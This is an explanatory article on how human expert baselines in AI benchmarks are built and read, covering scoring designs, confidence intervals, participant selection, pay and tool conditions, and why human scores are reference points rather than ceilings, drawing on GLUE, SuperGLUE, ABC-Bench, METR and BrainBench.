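# Human expert baselines in AI benchmarks: what the scores mean, and what is lost when questions are divided among people

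## What a human baseline is and how its number is produced

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same set to many AI systems, usually language models, and compare the scores. A human baseline is the score people get on the same set, reported beside the AI scores. It is an expert baseline if the researchers chose the people for their training or experience in the subject.

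Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability someone wants to know about), a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns answers into a score. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only for answers that agree with the answer key. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 81.3% use exact match for at least part of the scoring. The headline figure is then usually accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

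On its own, that 70% means very little. Guessing scores about 50% on true-or-false questions, 25% on questions with four options, and close to zero when the system has to write out a number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observes that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. But a ranking of models doesn't show whether the best one is any good, and a human baseline helps with that. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), government evaluators give the example of a 10% score, which a reader can judge as strong or poor by comparing it with a human baseline, provided the baseline is statistically robust. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, include a human performance level and a random-guess level among their 46 criteria for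 a good benchmark.

Most benchmark papers report no human baseline. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Asked whether each paper presented a human baseline on the task, the experts answered yes 146 times and no 305 times, or 32.4% yes. These answers total 451, six more than the number of articles, but the difference barely changes the percentage. In a random sample of 46 papers read by two reviewers, the reviewers agreed on this item 80.5% of the time, so the result is no more precise than "about a third". The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. In agentic benchmarks, where a system works through a long task with tools, baselines from people working without AI are rare, according to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of that type.

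### The participants-by-questions grid

A measured human baseline starts life as a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each question. Each cell holds a 1 for a correct answer, a 0 for a wrong one, or nothing if that person never saw that question. Take an invented benchmark of eight questions and four participants, and suppose that all four answer everything:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Correct |
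|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 of 8 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 8 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| David | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 8 |

This is a fully crossed design: every participant answers every question. The simplest way to get one number out of the grid is the pooled score, the share of correct answers over all participants' answers taken together:

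$$\text{pooled score} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{number of answers given}}$$

Here that is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%.

Thirty-two answers may be more than the researchers can afford. If each question takes an expert half an hour, the full grid costs sixteen hours of expert time. Dividing the questions among the participants, so that only one person answers each, brings the cost down to four hours. That is a partitioned design. With the same four people, each knowing exactly what they knew before, it might look like this:

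| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 of 2 |
| Ben | – | – | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 of 2 |
| Carla | – | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | – | – | 1 of 2 |
| David | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

The pooled score is now 4 out of 8, or 50%. If the researchers had assigned the pairs in the opposite order, with David taking the first two questions and Ana the last two, the same people would have scored 6 out of 8, or 75%.

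An overlapping design sits between these two in cost. Each participant answers some of the questions, and several people answer some or all of them. In the version below everyone answers four questions and every question gets two answers, for eight hours of expert time:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 4 of 4 |
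| Ben | – | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 3 of 4 |
| Carla | – | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| David | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |

That makes 11 out of 16, or 68.75%. A paper could report any of these percentages as "human performance", and a reader could not tell from the percentage alone which grid it came from.

### Three decisions behind the number

Anyone producing a human baseline has to decide who takes part and under what conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. The *AppSci-Bench* baseline instead uses two people per task, neither of them the task's author, each working alone with a soft limit of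 four hours. Both are valid human baselines, but they measure different things in different groups of people, and pay, time and expertise can each change the result.

Some published human baselines involve no participants. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts human performance at 100% on a benchmark of office tasks and on a set of household tasks for robots, and labels both rows "human = task doable". A note under the chart explains that people designed the tasks to be ones that humans routinely perform. The 100% may be a fair assumption, but it is not a measured score.

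Readers often cannot tell how many people took the test. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), Cowley, Natter and colleagues examined published claims that AI had outperformed people. For some language benchmarks, they could not find the number of participants, how the researchers had recruited them, or how much the participants varied. One claim that AI classified images better than humans relied on a single human annotator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, lists what developers should report: the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, a summary score with its uncertainty, and any important difference between the human and AI versions of the test.

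Researchers must next decide who answers which questions, and their choice limits what they can do with the data. Burnell and colleagues want to calculate the percentage of people an AI system outperforms, which requires a comparable score for each person. In the fully crossed grid above, a system with 5 correct answers out of 8 beats Carla and David and loses to Ana and Ben, so it outperforms half the sample. The partitioned grid can't be used to calculate this percentage, because David's zero comes from two questions that nobody else attempted.

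The researchers then have to combine the answers. Pooling gives every answer the same weight, so a participant who answers more questions has more influence on the score. Suppose Ana answers all eight questions and gets 7 right, while David answers only the last two and gets both wrong. The pooled score is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The average of their personal scores, 87.5% and 0%, is about 44%. When everyone answers the same number of questions, the two methods give the same score, as they do in all three grids above. Researchers can also count the most common answer as the human answer, or give credit if anyone in the group was right. These rules can produce quite different scores from the same grid.

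### Standard error and confidence interval

Even with all of these decisions settled, a second round of testing would give a somewhat different score. Different people might take part, the benchmark might include different questions of the same kind, and a person who hesitates between two options might pick the other one. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model scores, describes an evaluation result as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity", and this also applies when the test-takers are people.

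The standard error measures the size of that noise: roughly, how far a score would typically land from the underlying value if the researchers repeated the whole exercise many times. For a proportion $p$ based on $n$ independent answers, Miller gives the formula

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the study many times and worked out an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying value.

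If a human score of 70% is based on 50 answers, its standard error is 6.5 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%. An AI system that scores 80% on the same benchmark may or may not be better than the people. With 200 answers, the standard error falls to 3.2 points and the interval narrows to 64% to 76%. With 800, the error is 1.6 points and the interval is 67% to 73%. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, which is expensive when the answers come from specialists.

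In the partitioned grid, with 4 correct out of 8, the formula gives a standard error of nearly 18 points and an interval from about 15% to 85%, though it is only a rough guide with so few answers. In the fully crossed grid, with 20 correct out of 32, it gives a standard error of 8.6 points and an interval from 46% to 79%. These figures understate the uncertainty because the formula assumes that the answers are independent. The 32 answers came from only four people, and some of them, like Ana, tend to be right across questions while others, like David, tend to be wrong.

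Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. For one set of model results, the formula for independent questions gave a standard error of 0.44 points. Accounting for the grouping roughly tripled it, to 1.34 points. Answers from the same person also form groups, and the correction for them depends on how much people differ.

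To interpret an interval, readers also need to know what it estimates. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because it has to account for chance in which questions were included. A human baseline involves the same choice about people. The score can describe these four participants or estimate how people like them would do, but an estimate based on only four people is much less certain.

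Few benchmark papers report uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reuel and colleagues examined 24 benchmarks and found that 14 neither evaluated the same model more than once nor reported the significance or uncertainty of their results. Both figures cover results in general, most of which are AI scores. For human scores, Cowley and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of how much participants' scores varied, such as a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval.

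### Human raters and uplift studies

Two other uses of people in AI evaluation can be mistaken for a human baseline. In one, people grade an AI system's output. In *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026), human evaluators read anonymised reports from several AI systems in random order and scored each report on six dimensions. The evaluators were not asked to write reports themselves, so their scores don't measure how well a person would have done the task. Human ratings form at least part of the metric in 13.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, and a paper can describe its raters at length without containing a human baseline.

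The other is the human uplift study, which measures how access to AI changes people's performance. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies, and discussed 16 studies. Fifteen were randomised controlled trials, which assigned participants by chance either to a group that could use a language model or to a control group. The median study had 110 participants. Such a trial estimates the difference in performance between the groups, which isn't always positive, despite the name "uplift". The control group's score is nearly a human baseline, and could serve as one if an AI system took the same test alone under the same conditions.

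A human baseline can include work done by AI. *AppSci-Bench* presents its human attempts as a way to address the shortage of non-AI baselines, but its participants were free to use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark's own AI agent scored below the better of the two human attempts on most tasks. This result compares an AI agent with people who could use one, and because no group worked without the assistant, the people's contribution cannot be separated from the AI's.

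## Who the humans are and the conditions they work under

The language benchmarks of 2018 and 2019 are good examples of how participants and their working conditions affect human scores, because researchers later checked these scores closely.

### Crowdworkers and linguists on GLUE

GLUE is a set of nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions ask the same thing. Different teams had collected human scores for some of the tasks in different ways. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, used one procedure for all nine. They hired crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay. For each task, workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples, and anyone who got less than 65% right could not continue. The researchers then selected up to 500 test questions per task, had five workers answer each one, and counted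 the majority answer as the human answer. Pay averaged $17 an hour for the main work and $7.60 for the practice.

The overall human score, averaged over the nine tasks, was 87.1 out of 100. The best AI system at the time scored 83.9. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that another system reached 88.4 less than two months later.

But the workers had seen 20 examples of each task, and the AI systems had seen far more. On the task about pairs of questions, the workers got 80.4% right. BERT, a language model of the period, got 89.3% after training on 364,000 labelled pairs. When Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on 5,000 pairs, it scored 82.2%, and with 1,000 it scored 77.8%, below the workers. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write short instructions that matched the answer key for this task, so the workers lost points for breaking rules they hadn't been taught.

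To estimate how much unclear instructions lowered the human score, Nangia and Bowman recalculated the scores using only the questions on which all five workers agreed. The human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7. Part of that rise comes from dropping hard questions, since people are more likely to agree on easy ones. BERT had learned the labelling rules from its training data, so unclear instructions couldn't lower its score, but it still gained 3 points on the same questions. The workers gained 3 to 4 points more than BERT, which is a rough estimate of how many points they lost to unclear instructions.

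Expertise mattered too. On the grammar task, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. The score measures correlation with the answer key, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is complete agreement. The best AI system scored 65.4, one point below the crowdworkers and almost six below the students. The students had judged a separate sample of 200 sentences, which may explain some of the gap between the two human groups. Nangia and Bowman attributed that gap to expertise and called their own baseline a conservative estimate. Wang and colleagues kept that qualification when they wrote that AI had passed "the level of non-expert humans", but a leaderboard row labelled "human" omits it.

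### SuperGLUE and its audit

Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE as a harder successor to GLUE, with eight main tasks and two diagnostic ones. They took human scores for four tasks from other papers and hired crowdworkers for the other six. The human average on the main tasks was 89.8, about 18 points above their best AI system. By 2023, humans had fallen to eighth place on the leaderboard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that the best systems scored higher than people on 6 of the 10 tasks, and then examined how the human scores were obtained.

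On most tasks, people and machines answered different sets of questions. The worst case was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the human score came from only 100 of the 3,245 test questions. A random sample is as likely to raise the human score as to lower it, but one this small makes the score imprecise. With 89 correct out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 95%. The best AI system scored 92.4%, which is inside that range, so its lead on BoolQ could easily be due to chance.

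Sampling can't explain the result on ReCoRD, a reading task where people answered all 10,000 questions and the best system led by 4.7 points. But the workers on ReCoRD earned $3.60 an hour, the lowest reported rate for any of the tasks. The highest was $23.75, for the tasks that Wang and colleagues ran themselves, and pay for one task was not reported. Low pay gives people a reason to hurry, which would lower their scores and make the systems look better by comparison. Declerck and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and the evidence for it is thin. The $3.60 workers scored 91.7 on ReCoRD and the $23.75 workers scored 89.0 on BoolQ, but these are different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether pay affected the scores. Testing that would require running the same task at two rates of pay.

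Errors in the answer key also give AI systems an advantage. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key marks "true" for the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader loses the point, while an AI system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. Declerck and colleagues also describe a small test at a conference in Copenhagen, where 25 people answered six questions from a SuperGLUE task about word meanings. On three of the six, most participants disagreed with the key. Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that attentive, educated people can "fail" this task.

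Other choices favoured the humans. For most tasks, the human answer was a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual. For the tasks they ran themselves, Wang and colleagues admitted only workers who did at least as well as the median worker in the practice round. One task contained only examples on which the original annotators had mostly agreed. Wang and colleagues also excluded tasks from the benchmark if people found them too hard without extensive training. A system that beats this baseline has therefore outperformed groups of above-average crowdworkers on tasks selected partly because people can do them.

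Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so they can't be added up into a corrected score. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the results establish neither superhuman ability nor human superiority.

Answer keys are still a problem. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks to 117 online participants, who earned $15 an hour. On average, the participants agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers chose subjective topics such as humour and morality, so the average doesn't apply to mathematics or biology. When people score 70% on topics like these, the missing 30% mostly reflects disagreement with whoever wrote the key, and an AI system that scores higher isn't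 obviously better at recognising support or humour.

### An expert baseline in 2026

Wang and colleagues left out tasks that need specialist knowledge so that ordinary educated adults could take the test. Many newer benchmarks test specialist work, so their baselines need specialists. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine molecular biology with programming. For the human baseline, the researchers recruited people with a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Participants also needed at least one year of practical molecular biology and two years of Python programming, and the researchers checked their CVs.

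Participants had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for each one they finished, which works out to at least $40 an hour. The researchers prohibited AI use. To enforce this, they used the screenshots that the freelancing platform Upwork takes while people work, and compared submissions with AI models' answers. Someone with a second computer could get around the screenshots, and the comparison only catches answers that resemble a model's. But undetected cheating would most likely have raised the human scores, which were low.

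Twelve people completed the first task, thirteen the second and nine the third. Their average scores were 33%, 22% and 20%, with partial credit for each requirement met. On the first task, the eight AI models averaged between 70% and 100%, excluding attempts they refused for safety reasons. Every model outscored the median participant on each task it did not refuse. With only twelve people, the human average on the first task has a standard error of 12 points, but even the top of its confidence interval, about 57%, is below the lowest model average.

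The average also doesn't show that at least one of the twelve participants had a perfect score on the first task. This follows because a model with a perfect score on that task ranked only at the 92nd percentile of the participants.

Liu and colleagues think their baseline understates what these experts can do. The tasks required code because that suits AI agents, but a biologist would normally do two of the three with dedicated design software or by hand. Several participants lost points through programming errors, even though the researchers fixed simple mistakes such as wrong indentation before scoring. Participants also got no feedback between tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that with feedback, participants would have spent less time on background research and more on checking their work.

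The time limit may also have mattered. Participants worked 175 hours in total across 36 attempts, including two incomplete ones that the researchers discarded. That is about 4.9 hours per attempt, so many people must have worked until the limit or close to it. The AI models had an advantage because the researchers ran them at the highest reasoning setting available.

Liu and colleagues claim only that the models match or exceed "many members of a group expected to do well". Their data support this claim, which is narrower than "AI outperforms biologists".

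### What "expert" can mean

Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of an expert, and that other kinds of experts would get different scores. They define experts mainly by degree. A degree is easy to check, but it is evidence of training in a field, and a benchmark task may require only a small part of that field or a different skill, such as fluent programming. An AI system that beats such a baseline has outperformed typical degree holders under the conditions of the test.

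Years of practice are another common criterion. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the researchers recruited 256 people with an average of 12.9 years' experience, including former consultants from McKinsey, bankers from Morgan Stanley and corporate lawyers. Such experience makes a baseline more credible, but these experts still overestimated how long their own kind of work takes. Experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, none of which they had helped to create, and took 1.37 hours on average. The average estimate was 1.70 hours, about 24% too high. This matters because some benchmarks use experts' estimates when they have no measured times.

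Years in a profession can also matter less than familiarity with the particular material. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long skilled people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals with about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) also averaged five years' experience, but theirs was with the specific software project they were working on, to which each had contributed about 1,500 changes.

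*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, illustrates the difference between a software project's maintainers and outside contractors. The researchers took a handful of real problems from one of their own projects, recorded how long the maintainers took to fix them, and gave some of the same problems to contractors. A contractor's fix scored 1 if the maintainers would accept it as it stood, 0.75 if they would accept it despite small blemishes, and 0.25 if it needed changes first.

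| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (slightly changed for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers and often had to look up tools that the maintainers used every day. With a one-hour limit, the maintainers would have solved all four problems and the contractors none. With a two-hour limit, the contractors would have submitted four fixes, three of them acceptable. Four problems from one project are a very small sample, but the differences are large enough that their direction is hard to doubt.

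The contractors' times roughly predicted the AI models' success rates on these problems. The maintainers' times were poor predictors. For example, the models failed all 30 attempts at one problem that took a maintainer less than five minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of a "two-hour task" as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An AI system that can do eight-hour tasks in this sense can't necessarily do what an established team member does in a day.

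Researchers can also recruit narrow specialists. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 specialists on eight problems from AI research. Each specialist had done research directly related to the assigned problem, and they had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). That is a much stronger result than beating a general sample of AI researchers would be. Still, the best of two or three specialists may not be among the best in the field, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that the ratio would change with the skill of the baseline participants.

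Readers can't tell from the word "expert" alone who the participants were or what conditions they worked under. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about missing details in research plans, the row labelled "Human Expert" comes from two people with experience of machine learning research. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who call a baseline "expert" to name the participants' specific fields.

The most demanding definition of an expert is someone with proven performance. Declerck and colleagues contrast the vague human baselines of language research with IBM's Deep Blue playing chess against Garry Kasparov, whose expertise was not in doubt. Most professions have no world champion, so researchers would need a qualifying test, like the one Wang and colleagues gave their crowdworkers. Such a test raises the standard, but the baseline then represents only people who do well on similar questions,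 and they may be a small minority of the profession. If the test is short, some of them will have passed by luck.

Readers may picture someone like Kasparov even when the baseline consists of freelancers with suitable CVs. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A label such as "expert level" encourages the same inflated idea but has the opposite effect, because people who overrate the human participants will also overrate a machine that beats them.

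### How pay and time limits affect the score

The way researchers pay people can matter as much as the amount. For most of its longer tasks, METR offered people bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants. This gave them a reason to guess quickly, or to give up on a hard task and move to one with better expected earnings. When the researchers applied their measure for AI systems to people, they found that people had an even chance of success on tasks of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because they were paying people to spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers believed the payment scheme made the human result artificially low, but they had no group paid differently to confirm this.

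METR avoids part of the problem by calculating the length of a task from successful attempts only, but this introduces a bias. On a hard task, the people who succeed within the time allowed tend to be the fast ones, so the task looks shorter than it is. The paper acknowledges this bias, and an outside contributor of one of the tasks makes the same objection in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The participants' unfamiliarity with the material has the opposite effect, making tasks look longer than they would be for an insider, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

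Liu and colleagues paid a flat $200 regardless of the quality of the answer, as long as the participant had made a reasonable effort. This gave participants no financial reason to give up early, but also none to recheck their work.

Preparation time is easier to overlook than the time limit. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their specialists for 4 to 16 hours of reading before the test, and each specialist also wrote a short review of the relevant research. The GLUE workers had 20 examples. Declerck and colleagues recommend training and paying people properly, because developers put great effort into improving AI systems. Cowley and colleagues instead recommend participants who are new to the task. Newcomers are the right choice for their study, which compared how quickly people and machines learn something unfamiliar, but they would set too low a standard for a claim about professional work.

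### The model's tools or the expert's own

Researchers must decide whether people should work under the same limits as the AI system or as they would in their jobs. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that a difference in scores may come from the test conditions rather than from underlying ability. He describes three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can place human limits on the machine, as Nangia and Bowman did when they retrained BERT on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. They can place the machine's limits on people, as Liu and colleagues did when they asked biologists for code. Or they can give each side a version of the task that suits it.

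The argument for equal conditions is that they make a difference in scores easier to explain. If the people have better software than the AI system, a higher human score may be due to the software. Unequal conditions can also make people and machines seem to differ when they don't. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined a reported difference between people and machines in recognising objects in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. The difference disappeared when they made the conditions more equal.

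Jaffe and Sherburn matched the conditions for specialists and models unusually closely. Neither the specialists nor the models wrote any code for their experiments. Both described the experiments they wanted, and the same AI program carried them out with no indication of whether it was working for a person or a model. Both had 40 hours on one graphics processor within 120 hours of real time. The specialists could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This setup separates the quality of research decisions from programming skill, as intended. However, Opus 5.5 cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt as the specialists did, and it might have done better still with equal spending.

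The argument for letting participants use their usual tools is that a company deciding whether to give work to an AI system wants to compare it with specialists as they actually work, with their own software, notes and colleagues to consult. If specialists have to work without these to match the AI's conditions, their score will be too low for that comparison. Liu and colleagues say that a more informative baseline would let participants use their usual tools and workflows, even where these differ from the AI agents' tools.

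But in 2026 those tools often include AI. People could use AI tools in one of METR's task sets, and the paper warns that this may have raised the human scores. The *AppSci-Bench* baseline has the same problem. Banning AI keeps its help out of the human score, but many programmers no longer normally work without it, and they may do worse than they would have before they came to rely on it.

Researchers could avoid this problem by testing two groups, one with its usual tools, including AI, and one without AI, but this would roughly double the cost. If they can afford only one group, equal conditions are better for finding out why people and machines differ, and usual tools are better for claims about professional work. *ABC-Bench* compared biologists and AI agents under equal conditions. The agents were better than most of the biologists at solving the tasks in code within five hours, but nobody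 has yet tested them against biologists using their own design software.

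## Why a human score is a reference point and not an upper bound

The biologists who attempted the first *ABC-Bench* task averaged 33%, but at least one of them got a perfect score. So 33% is not the most that people can achieve, and it doesn't limit what an AI system can achieve. The same is true of human scores in general, although researchers sometimes call them "ceilings" and readers often mistake them for the highest possible scores.

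An upper bound is a score that no person or system could exceed, so a single higher score is enough to disprove one. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, give an example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields average about 70%, and leading AI models score 85% to 88%. Three facts explain how this can happen:

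1. A measured score records what some people did under some conditions, which may be less than they are able to do.
2. An average is lower than the score of the best participant.
3. If the answer key comes from measurement or proof, the highest possible score does not depend on human ability.

All three are open to objections, and the last one fails when the answer key is itself a human judgement.

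### Performance and competence

Firestone's argument for fairer comparisons between people and machines starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do when they use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip. On a test, they would lose the point, just as an English speaker who doesn't know Mandarin would lose it for failing to follow a sentence in that language.

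Psychologists who study infants constantly face this problem. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But in experiments Firestone describes, babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if it surprised them. They seem to know about gravity and to drop toys because they can't yet control their hands.

Firestone wrote mainly about machines that fail where people succeed, but the same reasoning applies when people fail where machines succeed. Some *ABC-Bench* participants lost points through programming errors, though they may have known the biology well.

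One objection to distinguishing competence from performance is that nobody observes competence directly. Every score measures performance, so a defender of human ability can always reply that people would have done better with more time, better pay or more sleep. That reply is empty if no result could count against it. Firestone acknowledges that the theoretical status of the distinction is still disputed.

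To tell whether a failure comes from the test conditions or from a lack of ability, researchers can change the conditions and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tract can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing the physical obstacle didn't help much, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

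By this standard, the idea that the *ABC-Bench* biologists would beat the AI agents if they could use their own design software is still a hypothesis. Even so, a score is much better evidence for a lower bound on human ability than for an upper bound. Unless it was a lucky guess, a correct solution shows that the person could solve the task, but someone who failed might also have been able to solve it.

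An employer may care about how well people perform on the job rather than how well they could perform. If radiologists read scans at the end of a long shift, their accuracy then is the right figure for deciding whether a machine would do better. But that figure isn't an upper bound either, since the same radiologists might read the scans better in the morning.

### The average and the best participant

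Unless everyone gets the same score, the average is below the highest score. In the fully crossed grid of eight questions, Ana scored 87.5%, while the group averaged 62.5%. But the highest score may be partly luck. Suppose 100 equally able people each answer ten questions, with a 70% chance of getting each one right. About three of them will get all ten right ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$). With 100 questions each, the luckiest person would still score a little over 80%.

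The gap between the average and the top human score matters only if people really differ in ability, because a top score can also be due to luck. Showing that they differ requires enough answers from each person. Luck is an unlikely explanation on some tasks, such as a programming task that takes hours, where it is hard to see how anyone could get a perfect score by guessing.

On some tasks, everyone may get the same score. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, for example, puts human performance on its household tasks at 100%. That score is an upper bound only because the scale stops there. A robot that cleaned a kitchen faster or more thoroughly than any person could not score higher.

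### Answer keys from measurement or proof

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can say offhand which two primes multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. With much larger numbers, there may be no person who can find the factors, though a computer can still check them in an instant. A test made of such questions can give credit for answers that no person could have found.

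Experiments work in a similar way, because people can measure results that they could not predict. BrainBench, introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), uses this to test predictions in neuroscience. It starts from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". Test-takers see both versions and pick the real one, so guessing scores 50%. The main results cover 200 such pairs, and another 100 created by GPT-4 gave similar results.

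The researchers recruited 202 neuroscientists and kept 171 after excluding people who failed the attention checks, did not rate their confidence or expertise, or admitted to cheating. The participants had ten years' experience on average. Each judged nine pairs, six of them from the main set.

The 15 language models did not answer in words. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model:

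$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to each word or part of a word, given everything before it, and $t$ is the length of the text. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

The experts scored 63.4% on average, while the models averaged 81.4% and every model beat the experts' average. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on that question raised the human score to 66.2%. The 63.4% score is based on 1,011 answers, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points if the answers are independent. Even if the true error were twice as large, the 18-point gap would be far too large to be explained by chance.

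We can learn very little about the best neuroscientists from these data. If every participant had exactly a 63.4% chance of answering each question correctly, about 11 of the 171 would still answer all six correctly. Some experts may be as good as the models, but six questions per person are too few to identify them.

BrainBench's answer key comes from experiments that people ran and published, and some published results are wrong. Luo and colleagues note that a single study can be unreliable and may not replicate. Someone who correctly predicted what a flawless experiment would find would lose a point wherever the real experiment got a different result. Some outcomes also depend on chance that nobody can foresee. The best achievable score is therefore probably below 100%, but this limit depends on how reliable the experiments are, not on how well neuroscientists predict them. BioMysteryBench,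 a biology benchmark whose answer key also comes from measurements, allows scores above the human score in the same way.

The models might also have picked the right abstracts because the papers were in their training data, or because the altered versions read less naturally. Luo and colleagues found no signs of memorisation, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. When the models were given only the sentences with the altered results, they did much worse, so they must have used the background and methods too. Clumsy editing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could explain part of it.

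Later work makes the models' success look less like scientific reasoning. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) tested versions of GPT-2, a small and by then old language model, that were trained on neuroscience papers. They matched or beat the human experts on BrainBench. Versions trained on the same text in reverse order did about as well, even though the reversal put each paper's results before its methods. A system can evidently exceed a human score without approaching the task as a scientist would.

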